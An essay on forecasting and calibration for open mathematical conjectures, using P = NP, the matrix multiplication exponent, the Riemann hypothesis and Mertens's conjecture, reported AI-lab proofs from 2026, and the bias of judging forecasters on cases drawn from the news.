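Mathematicians rarely publish probabilities for open conjectures, but in 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams did so for a list of problems in his field. He gave a 20% probability to P = NP, the statement that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Another complexity theorist thought this estimate was nearly 20 percentage points too high. Williams cautioned that the order of his estimates mattered more than the numbers.

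No one seems to have published a probability that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2, although many researchers expected it to be. The usual method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen's method lowered the exponent to 2.81, and later methods lowered it further (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The exponent must be at least 2 because the answer has n² entries to write down, and nobody knew of a natural reason for it to be higher.

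In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that the best known exponent in 2024 was about 2.371, and that the new proof shows any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, although the answer has only 100 million entries. This would have been hard to predict using the presumption of independence, because the question is about the best of infinitely many methods and has no obvious random model.

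Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the value 2.25 than by a proof of any exponent above 2. The probability that a statement is true and the probability that someone will soon prove it are separate forecasts, and an outcome can be surprising because either probability was low.

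Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the truth of the Riemann hypothesis surprised no mathematicians, since they had widely assumed it for decades. A heuristic argument also supported it. The argument assigns a whole number the value 0 if it is divisible by a square above 1, and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on whether it has an even or an odd number of prime factors. The hypothesis is true if and only if the sum of the first x values grows more slowly than x^(1/2 + δ) for every δ > 0. Sums of fair coin tosses, with heads counted as +1 and tails as −1, grow this slowly with probability 1.

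The coin model also predicts that the sum sometimes exceeds √x. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it does, which disproved Mertens's conjecture that it never would. Every value computed until then had agreed with the conjecture, so in this case the heuristic was a better guide than the computed values.

Some percentages published about a conjecture do not measure the probability that it is true. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a proof that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the zeta function satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6%. That figure is a lower bound on the share of zeros, and even one exception would refute the hypothesis.

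Suppose that someone gave both "the exponent is 2" and the Riemann hypothesis a probability of 90%, and that the first proved false and the second true. If 90% of the statements they rate at 90% are true, the probability of getting one right and one wrong is 18%, assuming the two are independent. If only 60% are true, it is 48%. The two outcomes together are weak evidence of overconfidence, favoring it over good calibration by less than 3 to 1. The Riemann hypothesis alone would have favored good calibration by 1.5 to 1. Distinguishing a true rate of 90% from one of 80% with reasonable reliability would take about 70 independent outcomes.

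The choice of cases can matter more than the arithmetic. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If our forecaster had also given that conjecture a probability of 90%, two of three confident forecasts would have failed, which has a probability of only 2.7% for a well-calibrated forecaster. But a refutation of a famous conjecture is news partly because it is surprising, so a list drawn from the news will contain too many failures. Proofs and refutations may also take different amounts of time to find, which would bias any sample of the problems settled so far. The hundreds of problems solved since September 2026 would make a better sample, but only for people who wrote down their probabilities beforehand and count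 every problem on their list, including those still open.
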